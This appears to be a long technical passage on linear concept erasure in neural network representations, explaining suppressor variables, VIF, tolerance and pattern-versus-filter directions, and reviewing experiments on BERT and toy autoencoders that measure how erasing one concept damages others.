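In Horst's sense, as summarised by Friedman and Wall, a suppressor is a predictor that correlates with another predictor but not with the outcome, and still improves the prediction. The regression usually gives it a negative weight, which subtracts the irrelevant part of the other predictor.

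Pandey and Elliott (2010), in *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research*, describe a study of administrators' salaries at educational institutions. At private institutions, administrators' education level had a correlation of only 0.014 with salary, but adding it to the regression raised R² from 0.22 to 0.36. At public institutions the correlation was 0.010, and R² rose only from 0.26 to 0.28. The correlations were almost the same, so they could not be used to predict which regression would improve more.

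Later definitions dropped the requirement of zero correlation. Shieh (2006), in *Suppression Situations in Multiple Linear Regression*, compares the two best known. Under Conger's 1974 definition, suppression exists when a predictor's standardised weight is larger in absolute value than its correlation with the outcome. Velicer's 1978 definition requires R² to exceed the predictor's squared correlation with the outcome plus the R² of the regression without that predictor. Shieh proves that every case that meets Velicer's definition also meets Conger's, and that the usual stepwise selection methods can miss suppressors. Someone who uses correlations to decide which network features a capability depends on could miss suppressors in the same way.

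### Erasing a suppressor in two ways

Suppose a representation has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, both with mean zero and variance 1. The kept concept y has a correlation of 0.5 with x₁ and none with x₂, and the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. The best linear readout for y then has these weights:

- on x₁, 0.5 / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.78
- on x₂, −(0.5 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = −0.47

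The regression on both predictors has an R² of 0.39, while x₁ alone gives 0.25. The ratio is 1.56, which is the VIF of two predictors with a correlation of 0.6. In classical suppression, overlap between the predictors improves the prediction.

Now let x₂ itself be the target concept. A probe can read it exactly from the second coordinate alone, so the obvious edit is to set that coordinate to zero. This leaves x₁, which still predicts 36% of the variance of x₂. The edit also removes the suppressor from the readout for y, whose R² falls to 0.25 if we refit it and to 0.17 if we leave it frozen.

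LEACE instead subtracts from each coordinate the part that x₂ predicts, which turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ − 0.6x₂, 0). The new first coordinate has zero covariance with x₂, so no linear probe can recover the target. The readout for y loses nothing, even if it is frozen, because 0.78(x₁ − 0.6x₂) equals 0.78x₁ − 0.47x₂, the original prediction. The original readout used x₂ only to remove the part of x₁ that x₂ predicts, and LEACE has already removed it.

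| Edit | R² of a new probe for x₂ | R² for y, refitted | R² for y, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Set x₂ to zero | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| LEACE | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Coordinate deletion is worse on both counts, since it removes less of the target and does more damage to y.

The tolerance formula gives the right answer for both edits if we apply it to the direction each edit deletes. For LEACE, we use the correlation between the predictions of y and x₂, which is zero, so all of the signal remains. For coordinate deletion, we replace the prediction of x₂ with x₂ − 0.6x₁, the part of x₂ that x₁ doesn't explain. Its correlation with the prediction of y is −0.6, so 64% of the signal remains, which reduces it from 0.39 to 0.25.

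### The same VIF with different losses

Deleting a single coordinate and refitting the readout lowers R² by the coordinate's squared standardised weight divided by its VIF. For a given weight, a higher VIF therefore means a smaller loss, because the other coordinates can substitute better for the deleted one. But the weight also depends on how the coordinates correlate, including the sign of the correlation, which the VIF does not reflect.

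Friedman and Wall studied this by fixing each predictor's correlation with the outcome and varying the correlation between the predictors. Nazifi and Fadishei (2022) describe the resulting regions in *Supsim*. Suppose y has correlations of 0.5 with x₁ and 0.2 with x₂. If the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is between 0 and 0.4, they are partly redundant. Above 0.4, the weight on x₂ turns negative. Above about 0.69, or at any negative value, the two together explain more of the variance in y than the sum of what each explains alone.

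| Correlation of x₁ and x₂ | VIF | R² for y before | Lost by setting x₂ to zero | Lost under LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 1.56 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The top and bottom rows have the same VIF, but setting x₂ to zero reduces R² 25 times as much in one as in the other. LEACE reduces R² by 0.04 in every row, which is the squared correlation between y and x₂. The reduction equals this squared correlation whenever a linear probe can predict the target exactly, so you don't need a collinearity diagnostic to forecast it in that case.

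Some suppression effects may be accidents of the sample. Nazifi and Fadishei simulated two predictors that together explained 49% of the outcome's variance, although their individual correlations with it were only 0.07 and 0.065. The predictors had a correlation of −0.981 with each other, which implies a VIF of about 27. In a comment on Friedman and Wall's article, Christensen points out that when two predictors are nearly the same vector, small errors in them can determine the plane they span, so a good fit may be luck. A high VIF is a useful warning of this, but Christensen knows of no way to find out except by collecting more data.

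### Patterns and filters

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they decode brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes between models that extract a signal from the recordings and models that describe how the signal appears in them. The weights of an extraction model form a filter. The pattern is the direction in which the recordings change when the signal changes. The paper gives the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a brain function originates before deciding where to remove tissue. A filter can mislead the surgeon because it may give large weights to channels that contain only noise.

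A brain-imaging study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, illustrates this with two hypothetical measurements. One is the behaviour of interest minus some noise, and the other is the noise alone. Adding them recovers the behaviour exactly, so the best filter gives both a weight of 1, even though the second is unrelated to the behaviour. The second measurement's covariance with the prediction is zero, and so is its entry in the pattern.

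The noise measurement x₂ is a classical suppressor because it has a zero entry in the pattern of the outcome y, (0.5, 0), but a non-zero weight in y's filter, (0.78, −0.47). As the erasure target, x₂ has the pattern (0.6, 1) and the filter (0, 1). Setting x₂ to zero deletes the target's filter direction, whereas LEACE deletes its pattern direction. A projection leaves a frozen linear readout unchanged if the readout's filter is orthogonal to the deleted direction. The filter of y is orthogonal to the target's pattern (0.78 × 0.6 − 0.47 × 1 ≈ 0) but not to the target's filter, so the readout of y is unchanged by LEACE but changes when x₂ is set to zero.

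Multiplying a filter by the representation's covariance matrix gives the pattern, up to scale, so the two point in the same direction if the representation varies equally in all directions. Otherwise they can differ widely.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, demonstrated the difference between a classifier's weights and a concept's pattern for concept activation vectors, which are directions that stand for human-understandable concepts in a network's activations. Researchers usually take these vectors from the weights of a linear classifier. Pahde and colleagues generated two-dimensional points that the concept moved only along the horizontal axis, then added noise along a slanted line. The classifier's weights tilted away from the horizontal, which reduced the effect of the noise, but the pattern stayed on the axis. If the slanted noise lies at 45 degrees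 and has ten times the variance of the background noise, least-squares weights end up about 40 degrees from the true direction.

They found the same in VGG16, an image classifier, after adding concepts to images, such as a timestamp in photographs of skin lesions. Because they had each image with and without the concept, they could measure the true direction. Patterns were closer to it than filters were in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. Filters were better for separating images with the concept from those without it, which is what they are trained for.

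An appendix to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to erasure. It covers any edit that computes a score g·x from the representation x and subtracts that multiple of a direction d, with g·d = 1. Such an edit removes all covariance with the concept if and only if d is parallel to the concept's pattern. Projecting out the filter therefore leaves some covariance unless the filter and the pattern are parallel, and another linear readout can recover the concept from what remains. LEACE uses the filter to determine how much to subtract and the pattern to determine the direction. For sparse autoencoders, Fel and colleagues recommend using the decoder's direction to specify a concept and the encoder's to detect it, since the decoder acts as a pattern and the encoder as a filter.

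They also compared directions in an experiment that used a training penalty instead of erasure. The task was to classify birds in photographs where the background predicted the type of bird, and the penalty discouraged the classifier from using the background's direction. When that direction was the filter, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was only 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as they moved the direction towards the pattern, and levelled off there.

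A pattern computed from a label also picks up other concepts correlated with that label, as in the medical example with sex and disease. If most of the nurses in a set of biographies are women, deleting a purer gender direction, estimated from biographies that differ only in gender, would harm "nurse" less than LEACE does. But gender would still be partly predictable from profession in the original data.

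### When an uncorrelated concept is harmed

A concept that has no correlation with the target can therefore lose information when an edit deletes something other than the target's pattern. It can also happen with LEACE, if no linear probe can read the target exactly. Let ŷ and ẑ again be the best linear predictions of y and z. The errors of these predictions are uncorrelated with every coordinate of the representation, so

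Cov(ŷ, ẑ) = Cov(y, z) − Cov(y − ŷ, z − ẑ)

If y and z are uncorrelated, LEACE reduces how well a linear probe can predict y if and only if the errors of the best linear predictions of y and z are correlated. When a linear probe predicts z perfectly, its error is zero, so erasing z does not make y harder to predict.

As an extreme case, suppose that y and z are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and that the representation is a single number, their sum. The best prediction of either concept is half the sum, with an R² of 0.5. Whenever this overestimates y, it underestimates z by the same amount, so the errors have a correlation of −1. To erase z, LEACE has to delete the only coordinate, so the R² for y falls to zero, as the tolerance formula predicts from the correlation of 1 between ŷ and ẑ. Some sharing of this kind is unavoidable in a network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

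### Ablations that leave the target readable

Researchers often delete a probe's direction from a running model to test whether the model uses the concept the probe detects, and they conclude that it does if performance drops. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe on the edited activations to test whether the deletion had removed the concept.

The main experiments used small four-layer networks with 128 activations per layer. They included transformers, the design behind most language models, and several networks that update a running memory, such as Mamba and the older LSTM. Each network learned to compute one of three things: whether a string of bits so far contains an odd number of ones (Parity), how deeply a string of brackets is nested (Dyck), or the combined effect of a series of permutations of three objects (S₃).

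Of the 60 new probes, four training runs for each of 15 combinations of task and network, 58 were within 0.02 of the original accuracy. On Dyck, for example, a probe of the transformer's first layer had an accuracy of 1.000 both before and after the deletion. On Parity, the accuracy of a probe of Mamba's last layer went from 0.987 to 0.988.

Deleting the direction lowered the transformer's task accuracy on Dyck by nearly a third, although nesting depth was as readable as before. On Parity and S₃ the drop was never more than 4.9%, so a researcher might have concluded that the networks did not need the information. Jiang explains both results with the example of a layer that stores a label twice, as (y, y). A probe may use only the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves the second in place, but it disables the model if later layers use the first copy and has no effect if they use the second.

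Jiang then used INLP to delete up to 100 probe directions, one at a time, and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. The losses below are shares of the model's above-chance accuracy, averaged over the four runs.

| Task and network | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
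| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.86 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| S₃, transformer | 96 | 0.19 (0.17) | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Dyck, transformer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |

On Parity and S₃, networks that had seemed not to rely on the information lost most of their accuracy. Jiang concludes that they did rely on it. This is convincing for Mamba-2, where the new probe was close to chance, but less so for the LSTM, which lost nearly all its accuracy while a new probe still recovered the parity 86% of the time. In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least one run reached the limit before the probes fell to chance. On Dyck, erasing random directions also did damage, since 100 directions are most of a 128-dimensional layer. In one run of Mamba on Parity, INLP succeeded after 23 directions and the model lost no accuracy.

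INLP deletes this many directions partly because it deletes filters rather than patterns. In the layer that stores (y, y), the pattern is (1, 1), and deleting that one direction removes both copies of y. LEACE would also delete only one dimension for a two-valued label such as parity. Some of the damage INLP does to other concepts may come from how much it removes.

Training a new probe takes little compute and can also check other kinds of edit. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) studies a soft filter that shrinks some directions without deleting them. A refitted linear readout can undo this by increasing its weights, except for the effects of limited data and regularisation. According to *SCOPE* (2026), training a new linear probe on the frozen features is already the standard test of deletion in research on making image classifiers forget whole classes without the original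 training data. But a linear probe can miss some of what an edit leaves behind. *MANCE* (2026) notes that after LEACE has made the group averages equal, a nonlinear probe can still recover the concept if the groups differ in how their activations vary.

Without such a check, a measured side effect may come from an edit that never removed its target. In the two-coordinate example, an experimenter who sets x₂ to zero would see the R² for y fall from 0.39 to 0.25 and might report this drop as the side effect of erasing x₂. Making x₂ linearly unreadable with LEACE would not lower the R² at all, so a correct forecast of no loss would look wrong next to the experimenter's result.

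## Computing the diagnostics on a model's activations and scoring a forecast

The tolerance formula uses the true covariances of a representation, which have to be estimated in practice. The estimates depend on the number of examples, the penalty on the probes and sometimes the list of concepts.

### The procedure

An engineer could use the following steps to predict which professions will become harder to decode from BERT's biography vectors if gender is erased.

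1. List the target concept and the kept concepts, and label every biography for all of them.
2. Run BERT on the biographies, save the activations of one layer, and divide them into a fitting set, a forecasting set and a test set.
3. On the fitting set, train a linear probe for each concept by least squares with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. Choose the penalty by cross-validation.
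4. Apply the probes to the forecasting set. This gives a prediction ŷ for each kept concept and ẑ for gender. Record how much of each label's variance they explain there.
5. For each kept concept, compute the correlation r between ŷ and ẑ, the tolerance 1 − r² and the expected loss, which is r² times the R² from step 4. If there are several targets, replace r² with the R² from regressing ŷ on all of their predictions.
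6. Rank the kept concepts by expected loss and save the ranking.
7. Fit the eraser on the fitting set, apply it to all the data, and train new readouts on the erased fitting set. On the test set, check that a new probe can't read gender, and measure how far the R² of each kept concept has fallen.

Ranking by tolerance alone could give a different order. A profession with an R² of 0.6 and an r of 0.5 should lose 0.15. One with an R² of 0.1 and an r of 0.8 should lose only 0.064, even though that is a larger share of its signal.

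Step 3 uses least squares because the tolerance formula does. Many probes are logistic regressions, for which the standard diagnostics need an adjustment. García-García, Bazán Guzmán and Salmerón-Gómez (2026), in *Multicollinearity diagnosis in generalized linear models*, explain that the diagnostics should use a table of predictors in which each example is weighted. The weight is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so an example at p = 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one at p = 0.99. Very unequal weights can make the weighted table badly conditioned even if the predictors are orthogonal. Of the 120 applications they reviewed, 36 included a diagnostic but didn't specify whether it used the weighted table.

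They also agree with Belsley that the means should not be subtracted. Subtracting them is right for erasure, because linear guardedness depends only on covariances and LEACE leaves the mean unchanged.

### Too few examples

If the layer has more dimensions than there are examples, the covariance matrix is singular and has no inverse, so the VIFs of the activations are infinite or undefined. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) fitted LEACE on 500 examples in the embedding space of CLIP, a model that represents images and text together. Standard CLIP embeddings have at least 512 dimensions, so a covariance matrix from 500 examples would be singular.

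Errors in the correlation r can be harder to notice. With more dimensions than examples, an unpenalised probe can usually reproduce its training labels exactly. On those examples ŷ equals y and ẑ equals z, so the computed r is the correlation between the labels. A larger sample reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 3,000 biographies and 768 dimensions, a probe fitted to a random label would explain about 26% of the label's variance on the fitting set. Step 4 therefore uses data that the probes weren't fitted on.

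Noise in the weights also affects predictions on new data, usually by making r too small. Suppose each estimated probe's output correlates at 0.9 with the ideal probe's, and the two estimated probes' errors are unrelated. A true r of 0.8 then appears as about 0.65, and the forecast share of surviving signal rises from 36% to 58%.

The labels can be used to correct for this. The error of an ideal least-squares prediction is uncorrelated with everything in the representation, so ŷ has the same covariance with the label z as with ẑ. It follows that

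r² = [corr(ŷ, z) · corr(ẑ, y)] / [corr(ẑ, z) · corr(ŷ, y)]

with all four correlations computed on the forecasting set. Noise in ŷ shrinks one correlation in the numerator and one in the denominator by the same factor, and so does noise in ẑ. In the example, the formula gives the correct value of 0.64. It works only if the noise is unrelated to both concepts, and it becomes unstable when either probe is weak.

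### Penalties and principal components

A ridge penalty makes the calculation possible but can change the answer. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the coordinates have standard deviations of 3 and 1, and the concept directions are (3, 1) and (3, −1). The ideal predictions are uncorrelated, so erasing one concept does not harm the other. The penalty α in the table is the amount added to each coordinate's variance before inverting the matrix.

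| Penalty α | r between the predictions | Forecast share of signal kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.53 | 72% |
| 9 | 0.92 | 15% |
| very large | 0.98 | 5% |

At α = 1 the squared correlation between each probe's output and its concept is still 92% of the maximum, so cross-validation might well accept this penalty. But the forecast loss would be 28% when the true loss is zero. The formula with four correlations gives a closer forecast of 8%.

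Scaling each coordinate to unit variance would solve the problem in this example because the coordinates are uncorrelated, but it wouldn't solve it in general. Sharma and colleagues standardised their features and found that ridge weights could still change drastically with the penalty while prediction quality hardly changed. They see no fundamental reason to prefer one penalty for interpreting the weights. A forecaster should therefore repeat step 5 over the range of penalties that give about equally good predictions, and distrust any ranking that changes within that range.

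Removing the penalty isn't a good solution either. Along a principal component, a direction in which the data vary independently of the other components, the least-squares weight is the covariance with the label divided by the variance, so a chance covariance can produce a large weight if the variance is small. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that unregularised probes therefore favour directions that don't have the expected effect when someone intervenes on them.

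A penalty also limits the VIF. Sharma and colleagues prove that, for standardised features, a ridge regression version of the VIF can't exceed 1/(4α), where α is the penalty. A penalty of 0.025 therefore keeps the VIF at or below 10, and 0.1 keeps it at or below 2.5, however strongly the features overlap. On their datasets, the largest VIF stayed close to this limit over a wide range of penalties. One feature in their superconductor data, the weighted mean of the atomic radius, had a VIF of around 10,000 without a penalty. A low ridge VIF shows that the weights are stable, but it isn't evidence that erasure would be harmless.

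The other common remedy is to keep only the principal components with the most variance. In the two-coordinate example, the first component has 90% of the variance. If we keep only that one, the two concepts become indistinguishable, and we would forecast that erasing one completely erases the other.

Language models can make this worse because of massive activations, a few values far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found up to 99.9% of a layer's variance on its first principal component. A rule that keeps 99.9% of the variance would then keep only one direction. The condition number of such a layer is also uninformative, because with 768 dimensions it would be at least 875 whether or not any two concepts overlapped.

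### The choice of concepts and data

Adding a concept to the list can change the VIFs of the others. If someone adds "registered nurse" to a list that contains "nurse", and the predictions for the two concepts have a correlation of 0.99, the VIF of "nurse" rises to at least 50, but erasing gender damages "nurse" exactly as much as before.

The VIF from the full list does matter for Ortho, an erasure method that Canizales and colleagues introduce. Ortho makes the smallest edit that sets the representation's inner product with the target's direction to zero and keeps its inner products with all the other listed directions unchanged. It computes this edit from the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between the directions. For directions of length one, their formula implies that the squared size of the edit is the VIF of the target's direction times the squared size of the edit made by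 an ordinary orthogonal projection. Protecting more concepts therefore never makes the edit smaller and usually makes it larger, which may put unlisted concepts at risk. Their lists had 150 to 300 concepts.

If the target's direction is an exact combination of the others, the edit generally can't meet all its conditions, and Ortho produces a compromise. For example, if two listed concepts have the same direction and one is the target, Ortho halves both scores.

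The choice of texts also affects the diagnostics. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* divided its prompts into groups with the same task, answer and length. In probes fitted on a whole task at once, differences between the groups accounted for a median of 63% to 82% of the probe's coefficient, depending on the model. A forecaster who mixes biographies from hospitals and law firms could similarly mistake a difference between the sources for an overlap between "nurse" and gender. Also computing r within each source would reveal this mistake.

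The texts used for the forecast may also differ from those the model will process later. To check, the engineer can apply the existing probes to unlabelled text from the intended use and recompute the correlation between ŷ and ẑ. A large change suggests that the forecast may not hold for the new text, but correcting it would require new labels.

### Four directions with the same condition number

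A single summary number may not reveal which concepts are at risk. Suppose four concepts A, B, C and D have directions of length one after whitening, so that the cosine between two directions equals r. If every cosine is 0.8, the Gram matrix has one eigenvalue of 3.4 and three of 0.2, and its condition number is 3.4/0.2 = 17. The largest condition index is the square root of this, 4.1, because it uses the singular values of the matrix of directions. Each concept has a VIF of 3.8.

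With a cut-off of 10, the 17 counts as a warning and the 4.1 does not, though both describe the same overlap. The VIF is below the usual cut-offs of 5 and 10, yet erasing any one of the concepts destroys 64% of the linear signal of each of the others.

Now suppose instead that A and B have a cosine of 0.889 and all the other cosines are zero.

| | All cosines 0.8 | Only A and B overlap |
|---|---|---|
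| Condition number of the Gram matrix | 17 | 17 |
| Largest condition index | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| VIF | 3.8 for all four | 4.8 for A and B, 1 for C and D |
| Signal lost when A is erased | 64% for B, C and D | 79% for B, none for C and D |

Erasing A harms three concepts in one case and a single concept in the other, but the condition number is the same in both, so no cut-off could distinguish them. Researchers also don't agree on a cut-off. Among the 100 applications in the review by García-García and colleagues that reported a condition number or a similar measure, 61% gave no threshold. The others mostly used 10, 30 or 100, and one used 1,000.

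### Finding the concepts involved

Variance-decomposition proportions can show which concepts a near-dependency involves. As Liao and Valliant explain, the sampling variance of the weight on predictor k is proportional to a sum with one term for each singular value:

Σⱼ vₖⱼ² / μⱼ²

Here μⱼ is the j-th singular value and vₖⱼ is the entry for predictor k in the matching eigenvector. Each proportion is one term divided by the sum. To apply this to concepts, we use their predictions, scaled to unit variance, as the columns of the table.

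When only A and B overlap, the smallest singular value accounts for 94% of the variance for each of them and none for C or D. The proportions correctly identify the overlapping pair, which the condition number could not do.

When all the cosines are 0.8, three singular values are tied, and their eigenvectors aren't unique. One valid choice gives these proportions:

| Condition index | A | B | C | D |
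|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4.1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 4.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Sum of the last three rows | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Adding up the proportions over rows with similar condition indexes shows that all four concepts are involved. Kovandzic (2006), in *collinearity diagnostics and competing condition numbers*, a question to a mailing list for the statistics program Stata, quotes a help file that recommends this. The usual rule looks for single rows in which at least two proportions exceed 0.5. Only the first of the rows with an index of 4.1 qualifies, so the rule identifies A and B but misses C and D. A different choice of eigenvectors would pick out different concepts.

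But the sums can't show which concepts overlap with which. *Examining Collinearities* (2023) gives an example in which five variables had large proportions when the last two rows were combined. This showed only that each variable was involved in at least one of the dependencies. To separate the dependencies, an analyst picks one variable for each and regresses it on the variables not picked.

Step 5 already includes the regression needed to forecast the loss from a planned erasure, so the forecast doesn't require the proportions. They are more useful earlier, for deciding which erasures to examine. A list of 100 concepts has 4,950 pairs and far too many larger groups to check one by one, and the proportions can show which groups are worth testing. The usual condition index threshold of 30 is too high for this, since both examples here have serious losses at an index of 4.1.

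### A fair test

The tolerance formula is a theorem for linear readouts refitted after LEACE. If you compute the forecast and the losses on the same examples, with no penalty on any probe, they must agree exactly, so their agreement isn't evidence that the method works. A real test needs new examples, and preferably readouts that the theorem doesn't cover, such as the later layers of the network.

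The test also needs many concepts. With ten kept concepts, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.37 for 28. Erasing each of 28 concepts in turn gives 756 pairs of a target and a kept concept, but the results aren't independent, because each concept appears in 54 pairs. If a researcher assigns pairs at random to training and test data, a fitted forecast can learn which concepts are generally fragile. It's safer to hold out whole concepts and develop the forecast only on pairs that contain none of them.

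Two scores are useful. The rank correlation, computed separately for each target and then averaged, measures how well the forecast ranks the kept concepts by loss. The held-out R² measures how well it predicts the size of the losses, compared with always guessing the average loss. If the losses are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the forecasts are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the rank correlation is a perfect 1 but the R² is −6. A forecaster could correct this doubling by estimating a scaling factor on the training concepts.

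The tolerance forecast should also be compared with simpler ones:

- **Label correlation.** The squared correlation between the labels y and z requires no network at all. If it forecasts as well as the tolerance, there is no need to fit probes.
- **Cosine similarity.** The squared cosine between the raw concept directions leaves out the covariance matrix, so comparing it with r² shows whether whitening helps.
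- **Readability before erasure.** A concept that the probe can barely read has little to lose.
- **Average fragility.** This is a kept concept's average loss over the erasures of other targets. It takes more work because someone has to carry out those erasures, although random directions could replace the other targets.

Average fragility may be the hardest baseline to beat. Suppose "poet" loses about 0.20 whichever target is erased, and "surgeon" loses about 0.02. Any score that happens to be higher for "poet" will do well, even if it contains no information about the target. A further test is to fix the kept concept and rank the targets by how much erasing each one harms it. Fragility gives every target the same score, so only a forecast that measures overlap with the target can succeed. For a held-out kept concept, the researcher should calculate fragility from training targets only.

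Some of the erasures should remove two or three concepts together, because the VIF gives the same ranking as a squared correlation when only one concept is erased. For these joint erasures, the sum of the separate squared correlations is an additional baseline.

If the readout is the rest of the network, the researcher can also multiply the planned change in the activations by the gradient of the output. This takes one backward pass per prompt and approximates the effect of a small edit, but it is less reliable for large ones. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* tested the method by switching off single features in four language models. When this changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. Those edits weren't concept erasures, but the result suggests that a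 forecast from covariances alone could predict a network's own behaviour poorly.

Finally, the losses contain noise. A researcher can measure them separately on two halves of the test set and correlate the results. If the concepts rank differently on the two halves, a low score may be due more to noisy measurements than to a poor forecast.

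## Erasure experiments on toy models and text embeddings

Several research groups have erased one concept and measured another that overlaps with it. Some of their results can be compared with the tolerance formula.

### Two features on one axis

The experiments in *Hidden not Deleted* use very small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. Each input has 16 features. A feature is absent 90% of the time and otherwise has a random size between 0.2 and 1, independently of the others. The network compresses the 16 numbers into four, so some features have to share directions. The researchers forced two features, A and B, to point in exactly opposite directions, then tried several ways of removing B from 30 such models. The errors in the table are mean squared errors.

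| Edit | AUROC for B's output | Error for A | Average error, all features except B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Delete B's encoder direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
| Train only B's output towards zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

This is the limiting case of perfect collinearity. Two opposite directions stay opposite after whitening, so the best linear predictions of A and B have a correlation of −1. The tolerance is therefore 0, the VIF is infinite, and the formula predicts that erasing B destroys the whole linear signal for A. In the experiment, the R² for A fell from 0.46 to −0.17, measured against the error of 0.0377 from always guessing A's average size. The formula gives exactly zero for a frozen least-squares readout, whereas the experiment used a trained layer that sets negative outputs to zero. No other readout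 could have done much better, because erasing the shared axis leaves nothing of A.

A forecast from the labels would have failed completely, since A and B are independent and the correlation between them is zero.

Training only B's output left A unharmed because it changed no weights that affect A, but it left B in the representation. When the researchers restored the old bias of B's output, B's AUROC rose from 0.504 to 0.820.

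Under LEACE, the average error of the other 14 features rose by only about 0.003, compared with 0.024 for A. Some loss is unavoidable when 16 features share 4 dimensions. If the readouts were linear, the R² values of 16 independent features with equal variance would add up to 4, the number of dimensions, and deleting any one dimension would reduce the sum to 3.

The researchers built models with 15 different angles between A and B, but they report LEACE's effect on A only when the two directions are opposite. This result confirms the formula at that endpoint but doesn't test its predictions for partial overlap.

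Networks can also learn opposite directions without being forced to. In a separate set of 1,200 training runs, the directions for A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% of runs when the features occurred independently, and in 48% when they never occurred together. If two features would each otherwise appear in a tenth of the inputs but never occur together, their correlation is only about −0.1. Two features can therefore have directions that lie almost along the same line even when their labels are weakly correlated.

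The overlap can change if the encoder is free to adapt. After suppressing B's output, the researchers trained the whole encoder on only the other 15 outputs. The length of B's direction shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025, and the AUROC of a linear probe for B fell from 0.867 to 0.508, although a probe made of decision trees still reached 0.718. B is independent of the other features, so it only adds noise to their outputs, and training reduced that noise. The average error of the 15 outputs fell to 0.0152. Most of this improvement came from letting the encoder adapt, since ordinary training on all 16 features lowered the error to 0.0165. Still, a forecast that assumes a fixed representation would have wrongly predicted damage here.

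### Raising the association between gender and profession

Holsteg and colleagues tested partial overlap on biographies by making being male and being a professor coincide increasingly often. They drew training sets of 75,000 biographies, half of them about professors, and raised the share in which the two labels matched from 50% to 90%, which raised the correlation between the labels from 0 to 0.8. They fine-tuned BERT separately on each training set and erased gender from its last layer.

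At 90%, LEACE left 7% of the squared length of the covariance between the representation and the professor label, and SAL left 0.1%. An orthogonal projection such as SAL leaves a share 1 − ρ², where ρ is the raw cosine between the gender and professor directions. That cosine must therefore have been about 0.9995, far higher than the correlation of 0.8 between the labels. LEACE always leaves at least as much raw length as SAL, because SAL subtracts the multiple of the gender direction that makes the remainder shortest. Both percentages measure raw length, whereas the tolerance depends on lengths after whitening.

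Skewed data can make two directions look nearly identical even if the network represents them separately. Holsteg and colleagues report that, in BERT's seventh layer, the covariance vectors had lengths of 0.12 for profession and 0.30 for gender when the two labels were unrelated. If these vectors are perpendicular and the layer represents professors and men the same way in every dataset, a label correlation of 0.8 adds 0.8 times the gender vector to the profession vector, and 0.8 times the profession vector to the gender vector. The lengths should then be 0.27 and 0.31, and the measured lengths were 0.28 and 0.32. The cosine between the resulting vectors would be 0.99.

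In this example, an orthogonal projection that erases gender would remove 98% of the squared length of the profession covariance, but only 9% of the squared length of the direction that separates professors from other people of the same gender. Most of the lost covariance came from gender information that predicted profession because the data were skewed. A drop in covariance on skewed data can therefore greatly overstate the damage on balanced data, such as this experiment's test set.

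SPLICE's lead over LEACE and SAL on that test set also grew when measured by accuracy on the worst combination of profession and gender. The same happened with social media comments in three languages when the researchers erased the language and made English comments increasingly likely to be toxic. But the lead depended on the classifier's penalty. In repeated runs on the biographies with a fixed, very weak penalty, the difference between the erasers was indistinguishable from zero, as the theorem about refitted readouts predicts.

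### Frozen readouts

Holsteg and colleagues also erased gender from the complete biography data, with all 28 professions. They tested both the model's original last layer and a refitted one.

| Eraser | Frozen: accuracy | Frozen: average of the 28 professions | Refitted: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.31% | 65.52% | 81.55% |
| SAL | 78.35% | 62.17% | 81.47% |
| LEACE | 81.07% | 65.09% | 81.62% |
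| SPLICE | 81.11% | 65.22% | 81.64% |

These results are consistent with the algebra. With a frozen readout, SAL reduced accuracy 12 times as much as LEACE, although both delete the same direction. With a refitted readout, the erasers' accuracies differed by far less than the standard errors, which were about one percentage point.

Some of the 28 professions are much more strongly associated with gender than others, so ranking them by loss would have been a good test of the tolerance formula. The published averages don't show that ranking. The part-of-speech experiments in *LEACE* (2023) have a similar limitation, since they give one prediction loss for the whole language model.

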